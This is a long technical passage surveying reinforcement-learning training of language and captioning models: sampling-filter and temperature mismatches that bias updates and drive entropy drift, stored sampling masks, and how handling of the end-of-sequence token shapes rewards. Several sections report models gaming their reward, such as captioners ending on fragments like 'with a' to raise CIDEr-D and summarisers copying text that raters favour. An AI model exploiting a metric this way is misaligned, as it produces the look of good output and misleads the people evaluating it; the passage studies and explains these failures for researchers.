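Recipes with no KL penalty don't give this bonus, but a filter still biases their updates. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains why with a task that gives every response the same reward. There is nothing to learn from such a task, and under plain sampling the updates cancel out on average. When the tokens come from some other distribution μ, the average update instead moves the logits in proportion to μ − π, which in the four-token example is +0.25 for A, +0.24 for B and −0.245 for C and D. A constant positive reward therefore moves probability onto the tokens that the filter keeps, and a constant negative reward moves it onto the tokens that the filter removes. Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update "drift" and the remaining part, which depends on which tokens went with higher rewards,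 "signal".

The drift remains even though the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Partway through a response, the expected advantage is positive if the response has started well and negative if it already contains a mistake. The average advantage over tokens needn't be zero either. When the loss weights all tokens equally, long responses count for more, and in mathematics training they also tend to fail more often. The average token then has a negative advantage, which causes a filter to push the model towards the hidden tokens.

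Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured this push through the policy's entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, with top-k at 20 followed by top-p at 0.95 and no KL term. When they counted responses that hit the length limit as failures, the average advantage per token was −0.08 and entropy rose by 0.012 nats per training step. When they left those responses out of the loss but kept them in the group's mean, the average advantage was +0.30 and entropy fell by 0.009 nats per step. Under plain sampling, entropy changed by at most about 0.001 nats per step with either way of handling those responses.

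A push towards tokens that top-k excludes accelerates, because it flattens the policy and so leaves more probability outside the top k. In a simplified model that Wang and colleagues solve exactly, the excluded probability x grows at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), so growth at x = 0.3 is 72 times as fast as at x = 0.03. Their longer training runs also showed runaway growth in entropy. With over-length responses counted as failures, entropy started at 0.30 nats, passed 0.5 at step 17 and ended above 4. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50.

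They then chose a baseline that makes the advantages in each group cancel when weighted by length, but this delayed the rise in entropy by only 17 or 18 steps. With this baseline and both filters, entropy peaked between 4.5 and 7.3 nats, depending on the random seed. With top-p alone, it peaked between 1.4 and 1.7 nats and then fell. Top-p can exclude only a limited amount of probability, but Wang and colleagues say that this limit doesn't by itself explain the fall. Under plain sampling, entropy never rose above its starting value.

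These runs show a biased update rather than a decoder exploit, since the policy lost reward as it flattened.

An importance ratio can't repair the bias, because no weighting of A and B can replace the missing samples of C and D. In the example, the correct ratio, unfiltered over filtered probability, is 0.51 for both A and B, so multiplying by it halves the drift but leaves its direction unchanged. In the two-billion-parameter runs, the allowed tokens held 99% of the probability on average, so 98% of the effect remained with exact ratios. Ordinary PPO, with four clipped updates per batch, made the effect seven times larger. A trainer may not detect the mismatch, because vLLM, a common generation engine, by default returns log-probabilities from before the filter, and these give a ratio of 1.

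### The same filter in the loss

Plain sampling avoids both problems. The other consistent choice is to apply the filter again in the loss, like the earlier repair for the minimum length. In the four-token example, the code would then compare 0.51 and 0.49 for A and B with the reference model's 0.625 and 0.375, which gives a divergence of 0.03 nats. The reference model has to use the policy's allowed set, because under its own set it might give a sampled token a probability of zero. The penalty is correct for the filtered text, but it leaves out the probability that has moved to C and D.

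The justification comes from *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), which studied agents for μRTS, a small strategy game in which most actions are invalid. The mask replaces the logit of each invalid action with a large negative number before the softmax and leaves the other logits unchanged. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual policy-gradient theorem holds for the masked policy.

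The paper gives an example with four equally probable actions, of which the third is invalid and the first has just earned a reward of 1. With the mask in the loss, the gradient on the four logits is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Without it, the gradient is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the update changes the logit of the third action, which the agent could not have taken.

Huang and Ontañón then trained agents to gather resources on maps of four sizes. Agents with the mask in both the sampler and the loss reached a return of 40 on every map, after 9% to 18% of the training time. Agents with the mask only in the sampler, which the paper calls naive masking, reached 40 on the two middle maps, 38.5 on the largest and 59.6 on the smallest, where they learned to cross the map for extra resources. With naive masking, the policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map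 the agents took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with the full mask. The final returns don't show these problems, and on the smallest map they make the mismatch between sampler and loss look helpful.

The proof applies less well to text than to games, where the rules decide which moves are illegal and an illegal move is worth nothing. A top-p filter excludes tokens based on the policy's current probabilities, so it may exclude a good word, such as "was" after "My name". A token outside the allowed set gets no gradient of its own, so an excluded word can return only if updates to other tokens happen to raise its probability.

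Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, brought masking to language models with NLPO, a variant of PPO. They suspected that the large number of possible tokens makes training unstable. Earlier methods had also tried to reduce that number, including TrufLL, which trains with a truncated vocabulary. NLPO keeps an older copy of the policy, refreshes it at intervals, and lets the current policy sample only from the copy's top-p set. Between refreshes, the current policy may give those tokens a total probability well below p, so the lower limit of log p no longer holds.

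The published pseudocode for NLPO samples with the mask but computes PPO's ratio from the unmasked policies, so as printed it is naive masking. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO was more stable than PPO and scored better in automatic and human evaluations. They also say that a model with 220 million parameters, trained with supervision and NLPO, beat a supervised model with three billion. The comparison with PPO is evidence for the method as a whole, but it can't show whether NLPO would have done better with the mask also applied in the ratio.

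### Stored sampling masks

The trainer can recompute the set of allowed tokens, but the result may differ from the original set because the trainer's probabilities differ slightly from the generation engine's, and an update may have changed the policy since generation. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the set, it excluded the sampled token about 0.06% of the time, or about six times in a response of 10,000 tokens. Each excluded token gets a log-probability of minus infinity unless the code adds it back to the set, as theirs did.

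DeepSeek (2025) instead uses a technique that its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 calls "Keep Sampling Mask", which records the tokens that top-k or top-p excluded during generation and excludes the same tokens from the policy during training. Both probabilities in the importance ratio are then computed over the same set of tokens. DeepSeek says that a mismatch between the sets used in generation and training destabilises training, and that combining top-p with the stored mask keeps responses in a consistent language. It presents the language result as an empirical finding but gives no measurements for it.

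Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the technique for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, with top-p at 0.97. It reports that training could diverge within a few steps if it kept updating the logits of excluded tokens. Its trainer sets those logits to minus infinity before the softmax, which the company says substantially reduces divergence between the policies. This adds a second laboratory's experience, but again without a side-by-side run. Wang and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 as other systems that replay sampling masks.

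The main drawback is the storage that the masks need. MAI-Thinking-1 writes responses of up to 128,000 tokens in training. With one bit for each of 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary, the mask for a single response of that length would take up 2.4 gigabytes. A list of the allowed tokens is usually much shorter, because models are nearly certain of most tokens. In one of Wang and colleagues' models, a single token was enough to pass the top-p threshold at 60% of positions. The list grows with p, however. Microsoft AI found that a higher p improved exploration but increased the overhead of transferring the masks, and chose 0.97 as a compromise.

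The best controlled evidence for the correction comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a nine-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model had already trained for 20 steps with a mismatched filter and had an accuracy of 78.7%. They continued training it for ten more steps in several ways, with four random seeds each, and evaluated every version with the filter on.

| Sampling in training | Probabilities in the loss | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy (nats) |
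|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | unfiltered | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | same filter | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Plain | unfiltered | 84.0% | +0.007 |

Applying the filter in the loss added 8.8 points (computed before rounding). The paper acknowledges that some of this gain may be recovery from the 20 mismatched steps. A test by TRL's developers, which Wang and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion over 300 steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Entropy ended at 3.63 nats with an uncorrected filter, 0.54 with the correction and 0.69 with top-p switched off, but each figure comes from a single run.

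### Is a filter worth having?

In the nine-billion-parameter experiment, the corrected filter did no better than plain sampling, which needs no stored mask and no second pass through the filter. It also did no better over 100 steps with the smaller model, reaching 69.2% on held-out problems, compared with 68% to 71% for plain sampling with the rebalanced advantages. According to Wang and colleagues, torchtitan, a PyTorch training library, now rejects any top-p below 1.

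DeepSeek's reason for filtering is to keep very unlikely tokens from becoming targets for the optimiser. When a token is sampled, the update moves its logit by the advantage times (1 − π(token)). For the same advantage, the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 moves about a hundred times as far as that of a token with a probability of 0.99. If such unlikely tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a response of 10,000 tokens contains about ten of them, and all ten get credit if the final answer is correct. Under plain sampling, this adds noise to the update without biasing it. The noise averages out over enough rollouts, but a single batch may contain too few.

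As responses grew longer in Microsoft AI's training, the model began to mix foreign words into its reasoning, and the mixed responses coincided with spikes in the difference between the training and generation probabilities. A reward for writing in English helped, and top-p sampling was similarly effective at preventing isolated foreign tokens. Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't test for this benefit, because their responses stopped at 2,048 or 8,192 tokens and they measured accuracy and entropy, not the language of the reasoning. A filter with a stored mask may therefore help with long reasoning, but no comparison in these reports has isolated that advantage. For short responses, plain sampling is simpler and seems to work just as well.

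Of the 55 reports and recipes in Wang and colleagues' survey that disclose how they sample in training, 46 use no filter and a matching temperature, and seven train with an uncorrected mismatch. Another 50 don't disclose their settings, including most technical reports on large models, so the survey provides little evidence about commercial training. Not every mismatch is deliberate. In the reinforcement learning code of Megatron-LM, a training library, the client leaves top-k unset, and the server then appears to use the default stored with the model, which is 20 for Qwen3.

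### Temperature

Temperature removes no tokens, but it can cause the same drift. In the film-review example from the first section, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of drawing "great" from 0.644 to 0.865. If the trainer ignores the temperature and every continuation has the same advantage of 1, the average update still raises the logit of "great" by 0.22 and lowers those of "dull", "long" and EOS by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03, in units of the learning rate. If the trainer also divides the logits by 0.5 before the softmax, it computes the same probabilities as the sampler, and the average update is zero.

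A sampling temperature above 1 reverses the direction in which entropy drifts. Wang and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model with no filter, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 while the trainer computed probabilities at 1. Counting over-length responses as failures, which had raised entropy under the filters, now lowered it by 0.012 nats per step, while leaving them out of the loss raised it by 0.022. When the sampling temperature was 0.7 and the trainer still used 1, entropy moved in the same directions as under the filters. When the trainer also used 0.7, the difference between the two rules shrank to 2% of its size when the temperatures differed.

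PPO's clipping can prevent importance ratios from correcting a temperature mismatch, although in theory they can correct it because every token keeps some chance of being drawn. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the ratio for "great" starts at 0.644 divided by 0.865, or 0.74, and those for "dull", "long" and EOS start at 2.0, 5.5 and 15. The usual clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. Because the ratio for "great" starts below this range, the token gets no gradient when it leads to a bad review. The other three start above it and get no gradient when they lead to a good review. PPO can then only make "great" more probable and the others less probable, regardless of how good the reviews are.

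The reference model needs the same temperature as the policy. Otherwise, the KL penalty is above zero before training has changed anything. In the film example, the policy at temperature 0.5 diverges from the same model at temperature 1 by 0.14 nats per token, or 7 nats over 50 tokens. The policy can reduce this penalty by flattening its logits until the temperature has no net effect.

Many trainers apply the sampling temperature automatically, but the version of the ROLL framework that Wang and colleagues inspected in their survey did not. By default, it sampled at a temperature of 0.95 with top-p at 0.7 and top-k at 50, and its trainer did not correct for any of these settings.

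### Serving a model under a different decoder

Even consistent training optimises only the distribution it samples from. If the film-review policy trains at a temperature of 0.5 throughout, its rewards come from reviews in which "dull" follows "This film was" 12% of the time. Serving the same weights at a temperature of 1 raises that to 24%, and training never computed rewards on samples from that distribution.

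Huang and Ontañón tested the equivalent change for masks by training agents with the full mask and then removing it. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest, where the agents spent most of their moves selecting a unit that did not exist. Training with the mask had taught them which legal moves were good but had given them no reason to avoid illegal ones. They still did much better than agents that had trained without a mask and been penalized for each invalid action, since those agents rarely earned any reward on the larger maps.

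A language model starts from a better position because its earlier training has already made most bad tokens improbable. In Wang and colleagues' 100-step runs with the filter in both places, the entropy of the unfiltered distribution fell from 0.30 to between 0.21 and 0.26 nats, so probability was not building up on the tokens the filter removes. Training with plain sampling and then turning the filter on also looks safe, since the nine-billion-parameter model trained that way scored its 84.0% with the filter on. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the nine-billion-parameter model trained with a filter after turning the filter off. A developer would need that test before serving such a model with plain sampling.

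## Image captions rewarded without an end token

The earliest documented case predates the film-review runs by four years and involves no sampling filter or KL penalty. Researchers at IBM were training models to caption photographs, and their code left the EOS token out of the text it scored. The models learned to stop mid-phrase. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) describes the failure and the fix in one paragraph of its supplement.

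### Self-critical sequence training

The method in the paper's title starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human captions. For each photograph, the model samples one caption from its softmax and writes a second one greedily, as it would in use. A fixed metric compares both with the human captions for that photograph, and the difference between the two scores is the advantage:

advantage = r(sampled caption) − r(greedy caption)

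As in GRPO, every token in the sampled caption gets the same advantage, and there is no value model. Subtracting the greedy score reduces noise in the update without biasing it, because the greedy score doesn't depend on which caption the model sampled. The method has no reference model, so the metric is the entire reward.

It worked very well by that metric. Rennie and colleagues raised the best score on the public server for COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, from 104.9 to 114.7. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, had submitted an extra human caption for each test photograph to the same server, and those scored 85.4. The metric measures how closely a caption resembles human ones, so a model that scores 29 points above people has probably learned something about the metric as well as about captions.

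### Why a dangling "with a" pays

The metric is CIDEr-D, a variant of one that Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) introduced in *CIDEr* to measure how closely a caption matches the consensus of several human ones. It breaks each caption into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. Each n-gram gets a weight, the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose human captions contain it, so common phrases count for little. For each n-gram length, the metric treats the weights in a caption as a vector and computes the cosine similarity with each human caption. The score is the average over the human captions and the four lengths, times ten. (Published scores multiply this by another hundred.)

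CIDEr-D adds two defences against gaming, which Chen and colleagues define as high scores for sentences that people judge poor. It gives no extra credit for repeating an n-gram more often than the human caption does, and it multiplies the similarity by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length in words. Neither defence does much against a two-word fragment. Adding two words to a caption of the right length incurs a 5% length penalty, and adding them to a caption that is too short reduces the penalty. A later variant, *CIDEr-R* (2021), relaxes the length penalty for long references and adds a penalty for repetition, but neither penalty depends on how a caption ends.

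Suppose the human caption is "a man in a kitchen with a knife", and the model can detect that the man is holding something but can't identify it. The table gives the two-word part of the score, using raw counts and invented weights: 1 for "a man", "in a" and "with a", 2 for "man in", 3 for "a kitchen", 4 for "kitchen with", and 5 for "a knife" and "a phone".

| Caption | EOS left out | EOS counted as a word |
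|---|---|---|
| a man in a kitchen | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| a man in a kitchen with a | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| a man in a kitchen with a phone | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| a man in a kitchen with a knife | 10 | 10 |

With EOS left out, the fragment "with a" adds two matching pairs and no mismatched ones. Naming the wrong object after it adds a rare pair that matches nothing, which lowers the score by 1.8 of the 2.9 points that "with a" had added. At these weights, finishing the phrase scores higher on average than stopping at "with a" only if the model names the right object more than 40% of the time.

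Counting EOS as a word gives every caption one more pair, its last word and EOS. The right-hand column assumes weights of 3 for "kitchen" followed by EOS, 6 for "knife" or "phone" followed by EOS, and 11 for "a" followed by EOS. The last is so high because people almost never end a caption with "a". (In a training set of 113,287 images, like the one Rennie and colleagues used, the highest possible weight is 11.6.) The fragment now contains a very heavy pair that matches nothing, so it scores the lowest of the four captions, below even a wrong guess. EOS adds nothing to the score as a single word, because every human caption contains it and its weight is log 1, or zero, so it affects the score only through the longer n-grams that end in it.

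In the IBM runs, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains in CIDEr-D until the researchers counted EOS as a word. They say this change "completely resolved this issue", but they don't report how large the gains were.

### The first end token

Rennie and colleagues' second rule is that the reward must be attached to the first EOS token in the sampled caption. An implementation can break this rule in two ways.

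If the model gets no reward for producing the first EOS, its captions run on. This can happen even when the scorer handles EOS correctly, for example if the loss mask stops one token too early.

If the code also rewards words after the first EOS, as it could with TRL's fixed-length `respond_to_batch` loop, a model can be rewarded for words that don't appear in its visible caption. For example, it can write "a man in a kitchen", then EOS, then "with a knife", and still be rewarded for matching "knife". Correct code scores and trains on only the tokens up to and including the first EOS.

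### The same endings in video captions

Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) encountered the same problem with short video clips in *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*. Their models wrote captions such as "a girl is applying makeup to her" and "a woman is talking to a". The researchers suspected that the models had trouble predicting the correct ending, while word pairs like "to her" and "to a" raised the score because they were common in the human captions.

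Their baseline was the average score of the clip's human captions rather than the score of a greedy caption, so the fault doesn't depend on that part of self-critical training. They followed the IBM advice and added EOS to the human captions when computing the reward. They reported that this "substantially" prevented incomplete sentences, which is a weaker claim than Rennie and colleagues made, and neither group gave figures.

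### What the omission is worth

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that self-critical training had by then become the standard way to train captioning models and had spread to summarisation and speech recognition. The warning about EOS did not spread as reliably. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) measured the effect of leaving EOS out of the reward. They took four captioning models that differed only in random seed and trained each twice from the same starting point, once with EOS in the reward and once without. They also deleted the dangling endings from the captions produced by the models trained without it and rescored those captions.

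| Average CIDEr-D of four models | EOS counted | EOS left out | EOS left out, fragments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 128.9 | 130.9 | 127.3 |
| Validation images | 126.9 | 129.8 | 126.0 |

This is close to the test for a decoder exploit described at the start. Removing the fragments removes the gain, and the remaining captions are slightly worse than those of the correctly trained models. Training without EOS therefore also made the models worse at describing the picture, though only by about a point on this metric.

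In the faulty runs, the share of captions ending in a fragment rose during training and levelled off at around 50%. In 90% of those captions, the last word was "a". Because the other half did not end in a fragment, a handful of good captions in a paper doesn't show that its code counted EOS.

The code can leave EOS out of the captions being scored, the human captions from which it computes the weights, or both. Leaving it out of only one also produced fragments but lowered the score, which would have given a researcher a reason to look for a bug. Leaving it out of both is consistent and raises the score, so the change looks like an improvement.

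Hu and colleagues then looked for the code of 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022. Twelve counted EOS, eight left it out of both places, and they could find no code for the other five. They also retrained three of the systems that counted EOS, this time without it, and the test score rose by 3.4 points for AoANet, 1.7 for X-Transformer and 1.6 for ExpansionNet.

Differences of this size can change some published rankings. AoANet reported 129.8 in 2019 with EOS counted, and M2 reported 131.2 in 2020 without it. When Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet without EOS, it scored 131.0. M2 may still be the better model, but the two published scores aren't enough to establish that. Other gaps are probably too large to come from the omission alone. GRIT scored 144.2 without EOS, 3.8 points above ExpansionNet's 140.4 with it. None of the three retrained systems gained that much on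 the test set from omitting EOS.

A researcher who knows about the problem has to choose between a lower score and worse captions. Hu and colleagues propose disclosing that choice with their library, *SacreEOS*, which generates a short signature recording how a training run handled EOS, which metric it used and how it computed the baseline. The library has no default setting because so many systems now use each version that Hu and colleagues decline to say which is correct. Signatures typed in by hand can also contain mistakes. For comparing old systems, it seems more useful to delete the fragments from their captions and rescore them, which requires only the captions.

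### Penalising the end token on purpose

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, address the opposite problem, that captioning models stop too soon. The human captions in COCO are about ten words long, so a model trained on them learns to stop at about that length even if it could describe much more of the picture.

Their method has the model write a caption, then lowers the probability of the EOS token that ended it, without using a metric or reward model. In the terms used for the other methods, EOS has an advantage of −1 and every other token an advantage of zero. The loss does not favour true or even grammatical text, and it has no minimum, since the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva limited the update through the training setup instead. They trained only the small component that connects the image encoder to the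 language model, used a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and stopped when the captions reached 60 tokens, the most that fitted on their GPU. The models degenerated at higher learning rates.

They compared the trained models with a simpler alternative, the original model with EOS forbidden during generation. Each cell below lists results for the original model, the original with EOS forbidden, and the trained model, in that order, on a set of images with detailed human captions. CAPTURE measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match those in the human captions, and GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

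| Model | Words | CAPTURE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 10 / 31 / 39 | 34.6 / 40.9 / 46.5 | 3.0 / 2.2 / 3.5 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 12 / 42 / 34 | 35.4 / 43.5 / 44.2 | 3.1 / 2.1 / 2.4 |
| PaliGemma | 10 / 34 / 23 | 35.0 / 40.7 / 43.8 | 3.4 / 2.0 / 3.4 |

Forbidding EOS mostly made the models string several short captions together. Only the coherence rating revealed this problem. CAPTURE still rose by 6 to 8 points because it measures content but not form, much as CIDEr-D without EOS does not penalize a missing ending.

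The trained models usually worked the extra detail into the caption instead of appending it, and much of it was relevant. Given only PaliGemma's caption, a retrieval system found the right street scene among 1,000 candidates 27% of the time before training and 59% after. But the models also invented more. After training, 7.3% of the objects that BLIP-2 with FlanT5 mentioned appeared in none of the human captions, up from 2.4%. It also mentioned 61% of the objects in the human captions, up from 44%. TinyLLaVA, a model of similar size trained on detailed captions, scored 6.3% and 63% on the same two measures. The first measure overstates invention somewhat, since a short human caption omits many things that are in the picture.

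BLIP-2 with OPT lost coherence, and Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva found a likely contributor in the code. The model's captioning training had ended captions with the newline token instead of the end token OPT had learned. The penalty therefore made newlines less probable and did not act on OPT's end token.

Longer training increased hallucination and repetition, so they recommend only a brief run, followed by supervised training where detailed captions exist. The evaluation may also understate the repetition, because they generated captions with beam search, a penalty on repeated tokens and a ban on repeating any three-word sequence. They report no results for the trained models under plain sampling.

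### Learned rewards

With a fixed metric, one can calculate a fragment's score from the formula. A reward model has no such formula, but it may penalise a sentence that breaks off, even if it never receives the EOS token, because people comparing two texts tend to prefer the finished one. If none of the comparisons it was trained on included a broken-off text, however, it was not trained to score one low. The next section covers how reward models use EOS. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva note that learned rewards in captioning, such as a retrieval model's success at finding the image, may also allow shortcuts.

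Hu and colleagues' check works with either kind of scorer. Researchers can score each response, delete the suspicious ending and score it again. If the ending raises the average score but readers find it worthless, something is wrong with the scorer or with the text it receives. The rule about the first EOS also applies to both kinds of scorer, because it concerns only which tokens to score and train on.

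Training with a reward model usually adds a KL penalty, which would have lowered the reward for the fragments. If the reference model ends a caption after "with a" once in 10,000 times and the policy does so half the time, that one EOS token adds 8.5 nats to the KL estimate. At a β of 0.05, this reduces the reward by 0.43. But this penalty applies only if the code includes the EOS token in the KL sum, and a pipeline that strips EOS before scoring may well omit it from the sum too.

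## Summaries cut before they are scored

The caption models broke off mid-phrase because the code left their endings out of the score. In OpenAI's early experiments, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy instead wrote a fixed number of tokens whether or not it had finished a sentence, so most texts had no proper ending to score. The researchers cut each text at a plausible place before anyone judged it. Later systems let the policy end its own summaries and penalized it for failing to do so.

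### A cut at a full stop or a line break

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, the model wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, and raters chose the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the summarisation tasks, it wrote summaries of Reddit posts or news articles, each up to 75 tokens long.

To give raters more natural texts, the researchers resampled each continuation until it had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut it there. For summaries, they looked for a line break between tokens 55 and 75. They called the full-stop rule a "crude approximation" of the end of a sentence, but it was easy to build into the training loop and made the raters' work easier.

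During reinforcement learning, the researchers cut the texts in the same way but did not resample. They gave a fixed score of −1 to any text with no full stop or line break in the right range. They had scaled the reward model so that samples from the starting model had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put −1 only one standard deviation below the mean.

Resampling during reinforcement learning would have distorted the KL estimate. The code would have kept only texts with a suitable ending, so the estimate would have included the logarithm of the policy's probability of producing such a text, as it does with a top-k filter. If half of the policy's texts lacked a suitable ending, that term would be −0.69 nats per response, and the policy could lower it further by writing fewer full stops. A penalty avoids this because every sampled text stays in the batch.

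Because the fixed score replaces the reward model's score, a continuation that would have scored −2 gains a point by having no full stop in the range. If the starting model's scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of its samples would score low enough to gain this way. The test is also a poor check for complete sentences, since it accepts the full stop in "Mr." as an ending and doesn't recognize question marks. Every summary that passed was between 55 and 75 tokens long, regardless of how much the post contained.

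### Credit for text that nobody judged

In a 2023 blog post that preceded their summarisation paper, Huang and colleagues went through OpenAI's 2019 code step by step. For a style task, the policy samples all 24 tokens, even if it produces an EOS token before the end. The code then finds the first full stop at or after token 16, replaces everything after it with padding, and passes the shortened copy to the reward model. It adds the score to the reward at the end of the response. The discount factor is 1, so a reward at the end counts in full towards every earlier token.

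Suppose the policy generates 24 tokens and the full stop is token 17. The reward model scores only the first 17 tokens, but the policy receives the score after token 24. Unless the loss masks the last seven tokens, they share the credit for a sentence that was already complete. It is unclear from the blog post whether the loss masks them.

If it doesn't, a good opening sentence also makes the deleted text after it more probable in that update, like the warning in the film review. Over many rollouts, this effect should average to zero under plain sampling, at least in the first update on each batch, because the score is the same whatever follows the full stop. It still adds noise to the updates on up to 8 of the 24 tokens in a style task and up to 20 of the 75 in a summary. The KL penalty does depend on the deleted tokens and keeps them close to what the reference model would write.

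Cutting summaries before they are scored makes a decoder exploit in the deleted text unlikely. But training has not taught the policy to stop after its good sentence, so anyone who uses the model needs the same cutting code. Without it, readers will see text that no rater or reward model assessed.

### Summaries that end themselves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length on quality, they kept only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. They then trained these supervised models with reinforcement learning, where the policy chose where to end each summary by producing an EOS token. The reward model gave one score to the whole summary, on a scale where the human summaries averaged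 0.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Length explains part of the improvement, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference rates fell by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger RL policy.

The 2019 policy had done even better on the same measure. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to human ones 96% of the time, but it copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The two results therefore can't show whether the new way of ending summaries helped, especially since model size, the starting point and how raters were instructed also changed.

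It is also unclear what the 2020 code did with a summary that never ended. According to a 2023 blog post by Huang and colleagues, the code stopped sampling at the EOS token and read the score at the token just before it. In their 2024 paper, they instead suspect that the code kept sampling past EOS and trimmed the extra tokens, and that it gave a summary without an EOS a score of −1. Both procedures score the same words when a summary is finished. However, the 2024 reproduction reads the score at the EOS token itself, which can change the score.

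### Where the score is read

Each number that a reward model outputs depends only on the text up to that token. During training, the code reads one number from each of two summaries and minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. In the reproduction, both numbers come from EOS tokens, which is why the outputs at other positions are meaningless.

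The response in the first section that scored 0.65 at its EOS token ends with "leave me alone?". If the length limit had cut it after "alone", code that read the score at the last token would have returned −1.83. If the limit had fallen one token later, after the question mark, the code would have returned 0.24. The difference of 2.07 is larger than 1.66, the average standard deviation of scores for reward models of this size on the validation data. The score of an unfinished summary, which Huang and colleagues call undefined, can therefore depend more on where the limit falls than on how good the summary is.

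A system that reads the score one token before EOS can still work if it also does so during reward model training. But the score at that token doesn't depend on what the policy does next, so a summary cut off after a complete sentence would get the same score as an identical summary that the policy ended there. A score read at EOS can reflect the fact that the policy stopped, because the EOS token is part of the reward model's input.

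If the same token serves as both EOS and padding, code that reads the score one position before the first padding token will treat the genuine EOS as padding. It then reads one token too early and gets 0.24 instead of 0.65. This mistake is easy to make when someone combines a reward model from one project with training code from another.

The score need not be read at the EOS token. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that newer OpenAI systems read it at a dedicated reward token. Other systems have marked the end of a response with ordinary text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) studied preference models, another name for reward models, for an Anthropic conversational assistant that ended its turn by writing the label that introduces the human speaker. A reserved token avoids the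 ambiguity of such a label, which can also occur inside a legitimate answer, such as a sample dialogue the user requested, where code that cuts at the label would cut too early.

### The EOS trick

In the 2024 reproduction, a summary that doesn't contain an EOS token gets a score of −1, whatever the reward model outputs. Huang and colleagues call this the "EOS trick". It replaces an undefined score with a defined one, and it gives the policy a reason to finish within the limit of 53 tokens. (The limit is slightly higher than OpenAI's 48 because their models split text into tokens differently.)

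The reward model alone wouldn't teach the policy this limit. The summaries in its training comparisons have a median length of about 30 tokens, but some run to 169, more than three times what the policy may write. The trained policies also generally wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and GPT-3.5, which judged them, chose the policies' summaries more often as they got longer. Without a penalty, this pressure towards length could lead a policy to keep adding detail until the limit cut it off mid-sentence.

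Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and a million rollouts per run. They report that their final models always learned to end summaries with EOS. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. It is unknown how much the EOS trick contributed, because the supervised models had already learned to finish their summaries and the only PPO setting the researchers tested with and without was reward whitening, which rescales rewards.

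The EOS trick, which gives unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, can raise a summary's score instead of lowering it. For two posts, the paper prints finished summaries by the one-billion-parameter supervised model that scored −3.4 and −4.0. Leaving them unfinished would have raised their scores by 2.4 and 3.0 under the trick. The pretrained model, which hadn't yet been trained on summaries, produced rambling text that hit the length limit on both posts and scored −6.7 and −7.4. The trick would have raised those scores by 5.7 and 6.4.

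The policies learned to finish their summaries anyway. One likely reason is that the supervised models seldom ran over the limit, so training had few unfinished summaries to reinforce. Another is that finished summaries improved. The trained policy's summaries of the same two posts scored 2.9 and 1.3, well above −1. These scores all come from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, which may not be the one the smaller policy trained against. Two posts are also too few to tell how often finished summaries scored below −1.

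### How large a penalty should be

The alternative is to subtract a penalty, P, from the reward model's score when EOS is missing. In an invented example, an unfinished summary crams in many facts and gets a score of 1.4, while a shorter, finished one gets 0.9. Finishing pays if

0.9 > 1.4 − P

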